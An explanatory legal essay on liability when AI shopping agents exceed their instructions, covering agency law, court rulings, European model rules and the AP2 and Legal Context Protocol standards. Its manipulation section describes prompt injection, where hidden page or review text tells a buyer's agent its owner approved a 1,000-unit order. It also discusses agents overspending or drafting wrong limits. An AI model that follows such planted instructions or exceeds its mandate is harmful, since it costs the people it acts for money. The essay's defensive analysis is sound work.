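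A more serious problem is that agency law's protection for the seller does not carry over to software. If a human agent has neither actual nor apparent authority, the principal does not have to pay, but the seller can usually sue the agent personally because, as *AI Agents and the Law* puts it, an agent is liable for acts beyond its authority. A program has no money and nobody can sue it, so the seller would bear the whole loss. A legislature that adopted the rules on authority for software would need to make someone else, perhaps the provider, liable in the human agent's place.

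Some European lawyers nevertheless start from agency law. According to Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting*, the orthodox European view is that an AI agent has no legal personality, and that its click binds the user only if the agent acts under a mandate enforceable against third parties. The shop must also have followed the rules for online contracts, which require a chance to review and correct the order. A signed mandate that the seller could check would prevent many of these disputes, and *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) predicts that verifiable delegation will reduce the need for apparent authority.

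### Protecting only a seller with no reason to doubt the order

A court could avoid the question of whether software can be an agent and ask only whether the seller reasonably relied on the order. Bellia's *Contracting with Electronic Agents* (2001) applies several theories of why the law enforces promises, including reliance, to contracts made by software. Under the reliance theory, the seller can argue that it shipped the goods, and perhaps turned away other customers, because of the order the manufacturer's agent sent. The argument fails if the seller suspected a mistake. UNCITRAL's optional article 8 is close to this rule, but it also requires that the user could not reasonably have expected the action.

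The rule encourages each side to take the precautions that are cheap for it. Suppose one order in 1,000 is a mistake like this one and costs $2,700, an average of $2.70 per order. If a phone call to the buyer costs the seller $5, calling about every order would waste money. But if only one order in 100 looks odd, and those include most of the mistakes, calling about those costs an average of five cents per order and prevents most of the loss. For mistakes that look like ordinary orders, the manufacturer's card limit is the only cheap precaution, so the loss stays with the manufacturer.

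An order for 1,000 sensors might look odd if the manufacturer had always ordered 100 before, or if its agent had asked for a quote on 100 an hour earlier. A seller has much less information for judging a first order from a stranger, so it would usually win the dispute.

The phone call in this example is to a person. If the seller's agent asks the buyer's agent to confirm the quantity, the buyer's agent may repeat its error, and the seller will learn nothing. A buyer that provides no way to reach a human makes its own mistakes harder to catch, and courts should count that against the buyer. A seller should not benefit from using an agent that misses mistakes a reasonable salesperson would notice.

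A court could also compromise. If the seller has spent $400 on packing and shipping and can easily resell the sensors, the court could let the manufacturer return the surplus and pay the $400. This resembles the German approach to mistakes and would suit standard components better than goods made to order.

### Moving the loss to the provider

The lumber dealer in *Ayer* had to honour the garbled price but could then recover from the telegraph company. A manufacturer might similarly pay the seller and claim the $2,700 from the company that provides its agent. This makes sense if the provider can prevent the mistake more cheaply than its customers can. A check that compares every order with the user's stated limit would have stopped the oversized order, and the provider only has to build it once.

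The provider's terms of service may prevent a user from recovering losses from the provider, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on users may be unenforceable as unconscionable. The seller has no contract with the provider, so it would have to sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and American tort law often gives no compensation for purely financial losses.

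Ayres and Balkin's *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) argues that the law should judge people's use of AI by objective standards, because AI programs have no intentions of their own and rules that depend on intention could leave nobody liable. These standards would govern the conduct of the people and companies that design, deploy and use the programs, and a firm would not owe less care because it had replaced a human with software. The argument is mainly about harm to others rather than the formation of contracts. Because it applies to users as well as developers, it does not by itself move the loss from the manufacturer to the provider.

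*Acting with AI* proposes a more specific duty for developers, called the Reasonable Agent Standard. A court would look at whether the system's interface and architecture force the agent to keep to the plan it shares with its user, for example by verifying the user's constraints before it acts. The court would not have to decide whether a particular output was reasonable, which would take machine learning expertise that most judges and juries lack. Some coding agents already need approval for risky operations. Agents that run for days or weeks would face stricter requirements, because a single permissions prompt at setup does little once the agent has been acting for some time. They would need repeated confirmations and logs that show when they began to depart from their instructions.

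Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The statute does not create a new claim, and defendants can still raise other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable. It may not apply to the oversized order, because a seller suing for an unpaid price is claiming a debt rather than compensation for harm.

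A discussion draft of a federal SAFE AI Act would go further and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This could let the seller sue the developer if the law released the manufacturer. But if the manufacturer has to pay, the seller has lost nothing, and the manufacturer may not count as a third party because it is the developer's customer or user. It is also unclear whether a mistaken order counts as an action "against" the seller.

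If the provider had to pay for everything, a manufacturer would have little reason to set a card limit, and careful customers would pay for careless ones through higher prices. Different companies may also train the model, build the agent and run it. If liability depended on which of them controlled the agent, each would have a reason to control it less. Dividing the loss according to the precautions each party failed to take would be fairer, but it would be expensive to litigate over $2,700.

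### Giving the agent its own assets

Another proposal is to make the agent liable and give it money to pay with. Kolt identifies Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) as the seminal article on whether the law could treat AI systems as persons. Allen and Widdison also considered legal personhood for computers that make contracts. A legal person doesn't need a mind, since companies are legal persons. Roman law provides a grimmer precedent. Enslaved people could trade with a fund their owner allotted to them, and the owner's liability for their deals was often limited to that fund.

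*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues for sanctioning agents directly. As agents run for longer with less supervision, they may do harmful things to promote their goals without asking or telling anyone, and holding people liable will not always prevent this. A competent agent that pursues goals will avoid an action if the penalty would set those goals back, whether or not the agent is conscious.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent has a fund of $2,000 and the manufacturer has no further liability. If the order falls through and the seller loses $2,700, the seller recovers $2,000 and bears the other $700. The seller could check the size of the fund before shipping, much as suppliers now check a customer's credit. The agent could prevent the loss most easily, by rereading its instructions, but the threat of losing the fund may not make it do so, because a language model doesn't automatically act to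 protect an account in its name.

The main danger is that users would keep the funds small. They would collect the profits from good deals while sellers bore most of the losses from bad ones, so personhood would work as limited liability for anyone who used software. Agents are also hard to identify, since users can copy, alter or delete them. *How to Count AIs* acknowledges that the law cannot deter an AI system that it cannot tell apart from others.

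Air Canada tried something like a personhood defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Its chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved customer that passengers could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, even though it had no money to compensate anyone. The tribunal rejected the argument and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

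The tribunal in *Moffatt* found negligent misrepresentation, which is liability for a careless false statement that someone relied on. It did not decide that the chatbot had changed the terms of the ticket or made a new contract. The case therefore does not establish that a company must honour what its AI system promises, though people often cite it for that. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts. A seller could use the same reasoning if the manufacturer's agent had falsely stated that it had permission to buy 1,000 sensors, but damages for relying on that statement could be less than the full price.

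### What *Amazon v. Perplexity* means for contracts

The most prominent American ruling on AI shopping agents concerns an anti-hacking law. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant that can shop on sites such as Amazon's. It takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute. The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization. In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. The JOLT Digest explains that the court distinguished between the user's consent and the platform's authorization.

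On August 4 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the injunction aside. Perplexity had argued that any intent the Assistant had should count as the user's. Amazon had argued that the Assistant's autonomous actions were Perplexity's, because Perplexity's servers directed it. Judge Smith wrote in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers with its help. On August 18 Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

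The Ninth Circuit did not make a general rule that an AI agent's acts are its user's, although PYMNTS's headline, *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026), suggests it did. The court was interpreting a mainly criminal statute, so it resolved any doubt against liability, which contract law does not presume. It also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution. The panel decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, on the evidence so far. It expressly left open tort claims and cases in which a provider controls its agent more closely.

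More importantly, the case was about access to a website, and nobody claimed that the Assistant had disobeyed its users. A court could accept that the manufacturer "accessed" the seller's site through its agent and still hold that the manufacturer did not agree to buy 1,000 sensors. The seller can cite the opinion to support treating agents as tools, but the opinion does not show who should pay when the tool exceeds its instructions.

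According to a footnote in the opinion, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A shop can therefore forbid agents by contract, and a customer who sends one anyway may be in breach. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, thinks Perplexity may still face other claims. Eric Goldman, commenting in the same post, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users, and expects courts to examine more closely what providers do to help them. A provider that does enough could become the legally relevant actor, though how much is enough remains undefined.

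### Consumers

The case for making the user pay is weaker for consumers than for businesses. It is fair to expect a business to set a card limit, but a shopper may not know that the setting exists. Shoppers also can't test an agent properly or negotiate the provider's terms, and a mistaken $11,000 order could use up a household's savings.

American credit card law gives limited help to a shopper whose agent overspends. The Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but it defines unauthorized use as use by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. The shopper would have to argue that a program counts as a person, and that giving it the card details did not create apparent authority. EU consumers who buy goods online can usually cancel within 14 days, which deals with many unwanted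 deliveries, but the right does not cover some purchases, such as hotel bookings for fixed dates.

The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit that drafts proposals for law reform, has written rules for consumers' AI agents. Its members adopted them in April 2025, according to the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for* (2025), but the rules have no legal force of their own. They call the software a digital assistant and cover the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier separately from the contracts that the assistant helps the consumer make with businesses.

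The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes the main safeguards. Under Article 6, the supplier must keep the consumer in control by letting them confirm or object to a transaction, or opt out entirely. Article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer if the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations. A hobbyist who asks for 10 sensors and gets 1,000 would have a strong case under Article 22, but would get no such help from Article 7 of UNCITRAL's 2024 law.

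At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised the concern that Article 22 could be unfair to traders, since it could leave the loss with a shop that had no reason to suspect anything. Tang also questioned whether the rules differ from agency law, since they describe assistants as tools but contain agent-like features. This second point is persuasive, because a rule that holds consumers to an assistant's expected actions but not to its unexpected ones works much like a limit on authority.

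The model rules may partly address the unfairness because they also cover suppliers' liability to third parties, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. If that liability extends to a shop whose sale fails because an assistant went wrong, the shop could sue the supplier as it could have sued a human agent. Participants in the webinar discussed suppliers as the parties best able to avoid the risk, and how insurance could cover it. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission praised the project but warned that some of the obligations might be too rigid and discourage innovation. The European Law Institute expects its project on model contract terms, which builds on these rules, to run until March 2027.

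### When someone manipulates the agent

The agent may also order 1,000 sensors because somebody tricked it. Suppose the seller's product page contains hidden text telling customers' agents that their owners have approved orders of 1,000. The seller knows that the manufacturer gave no such approval, so it can't claim that it reasonably relied on the order or on the agent's apparent authority. Under the tool rule, the order is still the manufacturer's, but the manufacturer should be able to undo it for fraud. A court should reject the objection that fraud requires a deceived person and only software read the text, because the seller used the text to get the manufacturer's money and the manufacturer had delegated the reading to its agent.

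A seller's agent may influence a buyer's agent without committing fraud. It may offer a genuine discount on 1,000 units or mention truthfully that the price goes up at midnight, even if the buyer's agent gives this more weight than a person would. One workable test is whether the same statement would be lawful if the seller made it to a human buyer. A false claim that the owner has approved the purchase fails this test. Hidden instructions deserve particular suspicion. Websites have good reasons to include product data that only software reads, but few honest reasons to tell a customer's agent to ignore its limits.

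The manipulator may also be an outsider. For example, a marketer who earns a commission on sensor sales could plant the text in a review without the seller's knowledge. Under section 164 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, someone deceived by a third party into making a contract can undo it unless the other side, in good faith and with no reason to know of the deception, has given value or materially relied on the deal. On that approach, the manufacturer could cancel before the seller had acted on the order, but probably not after the seller had shipped 1,000 sensors. If the outsider had instead stolen the manufacturer's password and placed the order directly, that would be closer to forging a signature, which normally does not bind the person whose name was forged.

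The European Law Institute's rules address a related danger for consumers by requiring suppliers to warn users about trading partners they learn are problematic (Article 15). Article 12 covers conflicts of interest, which matter because an assistant's own supplier can also steer it.

Who can most easily prevent manipulation depends on where the manipulative text appears. A seller can screen the reviews on its own site, while the provider is better placed to make its agent resist instructions found elsewhere on the web. The manufacturer can do little beyond capping the agent's budget. To recover its losses from the seller or the provider, the manufacturer would have to show which page misled the agent, and the provider may hold the only log of what the agent read.

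## How an agent's authority and the terms it accepts are recorded

When the manufacturer's agent orders sensors, the order lists a product, a quantity and a price. The seller's standard terms cover much more, including who pays for returns, what the seller owes if the sensors fail, and whether disputes go to a court or an arbitrator. If the firms later disagree about one of these terms, the seller has to show that it became part of the contract. The seller may also have to show that the agent had permission to place the order.

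### Notice and assent to online terms

American courts usually enforce a website's terms only if the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the user did something that clearly showed agreement. The Ninth Circuit set out this test in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), where it refused to enforce terms the site had mentioned in tiny grey print.

In a clickwrap design, the user ticks a box or presses a button marked "I agree", and courts usually enforce the terms. In a browsewrap design, the terms are behind a link, and continued use of the site counts as agreement. Courts are much less willing to enforce those terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the Second Circuit held that people who pressed a button to download free software had not agreed to license terms they would have found only by scrolling further down the page. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in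 *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), even though the link to the terms was close to the checkout buttons.

The company does not have to prove that the user read its terms, because courts ask whether a reasonably careful user would have noticed them. A user who actually knew about the terms can also be bound. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's software robot queried Register.com's database of new domain names every day, and each reply came with terms that forbade using the data for mass marketing. The Second Circuit held Verio to those terms because it kept querying the database after it knew about them. This is the closest older case to an AI agent reading a page, but Verio's own staff knew the terms, so the court did not have to decide whether a company is bound when only its software has seen them.

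### When software reads the page

Font size, color and placement decide many of these cases, but they mean little to an agent that reads a page's underlying code, which could easily have found the terms that Netscape's users missed. An agent that works from screenshots is closer to a human reader. Either kind of agent may skip the terms altogether. Appendix E of the Legal Context Protocol, a new standard for showing terms to agents, acknowledges that no binding authority settles whether an agent's purchase counts as its principal's acceptance of terms that were merely available.

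If the page would have given a person fair notice, the terms should bind the user even if the agent skipped them, because the user should not be better off than a person who ticks the box without reading. The case is harder if only software would have found the terms, because enforcing them rewards the site for hiding them from people. A seller could reply that users are responsible for what their agents found. That argument is reasonable against a business whose log shows that its agent read the clause, but weak against a shopper whose agent never mentioned it.

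Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, points out that several sets of terms may apply to one order, including those of the shop, the marketplace, the payment company and the agent's provider. Several acts could also count as agreement, from the owner's first instruction to the agent's click, and the terms may change between the instruction and the click. In one example, a company's agent places a routine order after the supplier has rewritten its limit on liability. Patel advises businesses to decide in advance which act will count as agreement and to save the exact terms in force at that moment.

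### Arbitration clauses and terms that forbid agents

Many lawsuits about notice arise when a company tries to enforce an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator and often bars class actions. The company must first show that the user agreed to a contract containing the clause. A user who did agree can still argue that the clause is unconscionable, which in most states means showing that both the process and the terms were unfair.

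Patel expects the argument about process to be stronger when an agent clicks. Companies normally answer that the user had a chance to read the terms and chose to go ahead, but here the user never saw the page. Still, acceptance by software doesn't make the terms more one-sided, and Patel expects courts to remain reluctant to strike them down. Stanford Law School's article notes that many people barely skim terms before they click, so a user who chooses to leave the task to an agent gives up a chance to read the terms that few people take.

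A shop may also forbid agents in its terms, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. If the agent's click binds the customer, the customer accepts and breaches the ban at once. The shop could sue for breach, but it would struggle to prove that a sale at full price had caused it a loss. If the shop knows that an agent placed the order and ships anyway, it has probably waived the ban for that order. If the click does not bind the customer, the shop can enforce neither the ban nor its arbitration clause against them.

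Some retailers accept agents and try to settle who is responsible for the agents' choices. Target treats an agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026). Such a rule is easiest to enforce if the customer personally agreed to it before using an agent, for example when opening an account.

### One purchase under the Agent Payments Protocol

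A seller's terms do not show what the buyer allowed its agent to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) stores that permission in signed digital records called mandates. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported its launch in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure sign-in.

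The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. Each starts as an open mandate, which sets limits, and ends as a closed one, which refers to a specific purchase. Accounts of AP2's launch use the older terms "intent" and "cart" mandates.

AP2 relies on digital signatures and hashes, two cryptographic tools. The holder of a private key can make a digital signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the hash.

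Suppose the manufacturer's owner wants the agent to buy 100 sensors for at most $1,200 while nobody is watching:

1. The agent drafts both open mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists the acceptable sensor models and a quantity of 100, and may list permitted sellers. The Payment Mandate sets the $1,200 cap and names the company's card. Both contain the agent's public key, so that no other software can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
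2. A screen with no language model behind it, called a trusted surface, shows the drafts to the owner. The owner approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface has them signed.
3. The agent finds a seller, which signs a checkout for 100 sensors at $11, or $1,100 in total.
4. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate with its own key. Both contain the hash of the seller's checkout, so nobody can attach them to a different purchase.
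5. The credential provider, which is the wallet or other service that holds the card details, checks the Payment Mandate against the owner's limits and releases a payment token.
6. The seller checks the hash and compares its checkout with the owner's limits. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout, and both return signed receipts.

Ordinary deterministic code must make these checks, even if the seller or the credential provider also uses a language model. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent, including the buyer's own, as a potential attacker.

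The owner's original instruction does not fully fit the format. AP2's standard limit on items requires an exact quantity, so "up to 100" has to become 100. AP2 has no standard limit on the price per unit, although a $1,200 cap on exactly 100 sensors keeps the average price to at most $12. The owner also has to approve particular products, which is difficult when the agent has been asked to find a suitable one. Developers can define new kinds of limit, but a seller whose software does not recognise a limit must treat the order as failing that limit.

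AP2 also leaves open when the contract forms. The seller's signature signals that it will fulfil the order, so the signed checkout looks like an offer and the agent's closed mandate like an acceptance. But the seller can still reject the mandate, so a court might instead treat the mandate as the offer and the seller's receipt as the acceptance. This would matter if, for example, the price changed after the mandate but before the receipt.

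If the owner is available, AP2 offers a simpler process in which the owner sees and signs the finished checkout. A seller that can't tell whether an order meets the owner's limits can also require this process.

### What a signed limit stops

| What goes wrong | Result under the owner's mandate |
|---|---|
| The agent orders 1,000 sensors at $11 | Blocked by both the quantity and the cap |
| The agent orders 1,000 sensors at $1.10 | The $1,100 payment is within the cap, so only the seller's quantity check blocks it |
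| The agent orders 100 sensors at $12.50 | Blocked by the cap |
| The seller's agent quotes $1.10 instead of $11 for 100 sensors | Allowed, unless the owner also set a minimum payment |
| The agent pays $11.90 each when an equally good seller charges $9 | Allowed |
| The agent accepts a no-returns clause | Allowed, because AP2 has no standard limit on terms |
| The agent uses one mandate for two orders | Forbidden, but a second payment might still go through |

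With the mandate, the seller receives the limit of 100 along with the order, so it could hardly rely on apparent authority if it shipped 1,000. The $1,200 cap goes to the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor, but the seller does not normally see it. This protects the manufacturer in the negotiation, because a seller that knew the cap would have less reason to accept $11.

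Poor choices within the limits are harder to catch. Hidden text on a web page might lead the agent to choose the worst of the permitted sellers, and the order would still pass every check. AP2's designers accept this risk and rely on the limits to contain the loss. The manufacturer can lose at most $1,200 on a single order, which may be tolerable. A consumer who has approved $5,000 for a holiday could lose more.

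The rule against using a mandate twice depends largely on the agent, which must wait for a rejection before it tries another order. Developers are supposed to enforce this with code that the language model can't control. If that code fails, two sellers could each receive an order that looks valid, and neither would know about the other order. The credential provider, network or processor may reject the second payment, but AP2 does not require them to.

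The most serious weakness is in the first step, where the agent drafts the limits that are supposed to control it. If the owner asks for 10 sensors and the agent drafts a mandate for 100, the owner can catch the mistake on the trusted surface only by reading the mandate carefully. People who click through terms of service may do the same with mandates. Once the owner approves the mandate, every later check compares the order with the wrong limit, and the approval is the seller's best evidence that the order was authorized.

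### How the Legal Context Protocol records terms

AP2 leaves the contents of the seller's checkout to other protocols, so the signed record may not include the seller's full terms. The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) is meant to fill that gap. The American Arbitration Association and the technology company Integra Ledger launched it on June 24, 2026. Google, IBM and Wayfair are among the founding contributors, according to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*.

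A draft of version 1.4 shows how little a website has to do. Under the Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, the site must publish a small file at a fixed address, and the file must link to the site's terms as a separate, downloadable document. Everything else is optional. The draft describes four levels:

- At Level 1, the site only publishes the link.
- At Level 2, it adds a hash of the terms, which the seller includes in the transaction.
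- At Level 3, the buyer's agent signs the hash together with the details of the deal and the time.
- At Level 4, the file also states how and where the parties will resolve disputes, and gives contacts for returns and legal complaints.

Under the Legal Context Protocol's *Level 1*, a buyer who finds the terms and goes ahead with the purchase is treated as having affirmatively consented. That is optimistic, because Level 1 is a form of browsewrap, and the link in *Nguyen* was not enough to establish consent. But the fixed address makes the terms easier for software to find, so the seller would have a better argument if the buyer's agent is known to have opened the file.

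Level 2 lets the firms check which terms applied to a sale. Suppose the seller changes its returns policy a week after the sale. At Level 1, each firm depends on its own saved copy, and a court may have to decide which copy is genuine. At Level 2, either firm can compute the hash of its copy and compare it with the hash recorded with the payment. Somebody still has to keep the document, because nobody can reconstruct it from the hash.

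Level 3 gives the seller its strongest evidence of agreement. But a buyer with a signature on file could still argue that the agent had no authority to sign, or that the seller had tricked it, so *Appendix E* goes too far in claiming that such a buyer cannot later deny having consented. The American Arbitration Association more carefully describes the protocol as evidence that supports enforcement, rather than something that makes an agreement enforceable.

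The association also has a commercial interest in Level 4, because it charges fees to administer disputes. But the standard does not require arbitration, and the draft's sample buyer's policy accepts the rules of two competing institutions.

### When a person must approve

PYMNTS describes the Legal Context Protocol as halting high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. The core standard contains no such requirement, and the American Arbitration Association states that the protocol "is not a checkpoint in the transaction". The pause comes from rules that the buyer sets for its own agent. The Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy*, which is only advisory, suggests asking a person to approve:

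- commitments above a set amount;
- terms under the law of a new jurisdiction, or with a new dispute-resolution body;
- a first purchase from any seller;
- anything else the agent flags as unusual.

The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A* gives the example of a company whose agent may sign on its own for amounts up to $10,000. When the agent proposes an annual commitment of $25,000, a person reviews the terms and approves them before the agent signs.

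The unread sensor deal is worth only $1,100, but the suggested rules would require a person at the manufacturer to approve it because the two firms had never dealt with each other. That would remove much of the benefit of an agent that can find new suppliers overnight. But if the manufacturer switched off the rule on first purchases, it would lose the check on the sellers it knew least about.

The buyer's policy software mainly checks structured fields, such as the amount and the place for resolving disputes, instead of interpreting the text of the terms. Instructions hidden in the text therefore can't make it approve a deal, but it may miss anything the fields leave out. For example, the fields could look ordinary even if the seller's terms exclude liability for faulty sensors.

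### How other protocols differ

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol handles checkout and provides the agent with links to the seller's terms of use, privacy policy and returns policy. A link shows where the terms were but doesn't prove what they were on the day of the sale. According to the Legal Context Protocol's integration notes, a seller can already add a hash to the data that contains these links.

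The card networks put more emphasis on identifying the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay help a shop tell a recognised shopping agent from an unknown bot. A comparison published by the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) lists consumer authorization and spending limits among the features of the networks' schemes, but not the seller's terms. The comparison promotes LCP, although AP2's own specification confirms that AP2 leaves dispute handling to others.

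### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed this exact record, so it is good evidence that the record came from its stated source and hasn't been altered. If the mandate says 100, the seller can't later change it to 1,000 without making the signature invalid.

How well the signature identifies a person depends on who controls the key. AP2 lets users sign with their own digital credential, but it also lets the agent's provider sign after the user approves the mandate on the provider's screen. In that case the signature is the provider's statement that the user approved. The provider may be a defendant in the dispute, so a court should want other evidence as well, such as a record of a fingerprint check by the user.

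The AP2 specification says that verified mandates can serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. They are more accurately described as evidence of what the parties signed, because the user may have approved the screen without looking at it. Failing to look rarely affects whether there is a contract, since the objective test does not require anyone to have read the terms. For the same reason, *Appendix E* is right that a reliable record can often replace an inquiry into whether the agent understood the terms.

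In a case of mistake or fraud, a court has to ask what a party knew and why it acted. A signature doesn't show this, because it looks the same whether the agent chose well or was misled by hidden text. Patel recommends keeping separate records of what the user instructed, what the system inferred, what the seller presented and what the agent accepted. AP2 and LCP can record most of this, but not the system's inferences. Evidence of why the agent chose a particular seller, if it exists, will usually be in the provider's logs.

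### Adoption, and what the bank cannot see

Few purchases produce such records yet. Lumar's *AP2*, a software vendor's page last checked in July 2026, describes the protocol as in early pilots, with no upward trend. AP2's own documentation places fully delegated purchases in the near future. Forter's figures for late November also suggest that such records are rare, since most agent orders went through shops' ordinary web pages and the rest did not necessarily involve signed mandates. The American Arbitration Association cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that agents will be involved in 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028, but the forecast does not estimate how many will use LCP.

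Without a mandate, a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Panelists at a banking conference in November discussed who should pay when the two differ, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). The answer depends partly on the card. Under federal law, a shopper can dispute a credit card charge for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The debit card rules mainly protect against unauthorised transfers. They generally don't cover transfers by someone the shopper gave the card or password to, unless the shopper had already told the bank to stop them. If a court treated an agent like such a person, the shopper would probably lose. Neither set of rules fits well when the seller has delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

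A New York enforcement attorney on the panel argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This is fair if the instructions were clear, and mandates would make that easier to tell. If an order breaks the signed limits, the seller or a payment company failed to make a required check and should normally bear the loss. If the limits differ from what the user asked for, the provider's agent drafted them wrongly, although the provider will point out that the user approved them. If the agent stayed within correct limits but chose badly, the seller should keep its money, and the user can complain only to the provider.

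Even with AP2, the bank may not be able to tell these cases apart. It sees the amount, the seller and the payment limits in the Payment Mandate, but the items are in the Checkout Mandate, which goes to the seller. The bank therefore cannot see whether a $5,000 holiday was booked for the right weekend. In a dispute, a card network could use the shared hash to match the two mandates, but version 0.2 provides no automated way to request the Checkout Mandate and does not specify how long anyone must keep it.

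## How an AI agent can make its promise credible

Signed mandates and hashed terms help a court decide a dispute after a deal has gone wrong. Before it ships the sensors, though, the seller's agent needs a reason to believe that the buyer will pay. The threat of a lawsuit may be enough, depending on how much the buyer can expect to lose by breaking its promise.

### How large the damages must be

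The standard example of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two researchers interested in games without binding agreements had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row in early 1950. In a version for the sensor deal, each firm either cooperates, by paying or shipping as agreed, or defects. The numbers measure how well each firm does, with the buyer's result first.

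| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The buyer does better by defecting, whatever the seller does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the seller cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the seller defects. The seller is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

Now suppose the firms have a contract under which a firm that defects pays damages of d to the other, unless both defect. Against a seller that cooperates, the buyer gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − d by defecting. Against a seller that defects, it gets d by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore better in both cases, or dominant, when d is greater than 2. With smaller damages, such as 1.5, the buyer still does better by defecting on a cooperating seller, getting 3.5 instead of 3.

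Victims don't always recover their damages. If they recover them with probability p, a defector pays pd on average, and the condition becomes pd > 2. Courts normally try to put the victim in the position it would have been in if the other side had performed. Here that means d = 3, so the contract deters defection only if p is above two-thirds.

The rules on attribution and mistake affect cooperation because they change how often victims recover damages. Suppose victims recover in 80% of cases, so that pd is 2.4, and a legislature then lets principals disown any deal in which their AI agent did something they had not expected. If a quarter of the defectors who would have had to pay now escape, p falls to 60% and pd to 1.8, and defecting on a cooperative partner is profitable again. The firms could agree on damages above 3.33 to restore the deterrent, but common-law courts generally refuse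 to enforce a sum that works as a penalty. The rule also hurts principals who would never use it, because the other side can't tell in advance who they are.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out legal costs and honest mistakes. A manufacturer that could be held to an $11,000 order might decide not to use an agent at all, and the trade would still be lost. A limited exception such as UNCITRAL's article 8 should lower p much less than a general right to disown the agent's deals. Article 8 releases the user only if the other side should have known that something was wrong, and a seller can mostly avoid that risk by checking deals that look odd.

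### The parts of a promise

Two agents can rely on a promise only if they agree on what was promised and whether it is still in force. Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which several programs interact, write a commitment as a relation with four parts. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, uses the form C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The buyer's side of the sensor deal would be C(buyer, seller, 100 sensors delivered, $1,100 paid), which means the buyer owes the seller $1,100 once the sensors arrive. The seller makes a matching commitment to deliver.

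The parties change a commitment through a small set of operations:

- create: the buyer makes the promise;
- detach: the sensors arrive, so the buyer now owes the money unconditionally;
- discharge: the buyer pays;
- cancel: the buyer withdraws the promise;
- release: the seller lets the buyer off;
- delegate: another firm takes over the debt;
- assign: the seller transfers the right to be paid.

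An earlier version by Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, also includes the group in which the parties deal, such as a marketplace. The group's rules govern the commitment, and the group can release the debtor or settle a dispute. The commitment's cancellation policy largely determines how much the seller can rely on the buyer's promise. The promise gives the seller no assurance if the buyer can cancel at will. It is firmest if the buyer can never cancel, but Singh considers such commitments too inflexible for most applications. Most useful policies are in between, such as letting the buyer cancel for a $200 fee until the seller ships.

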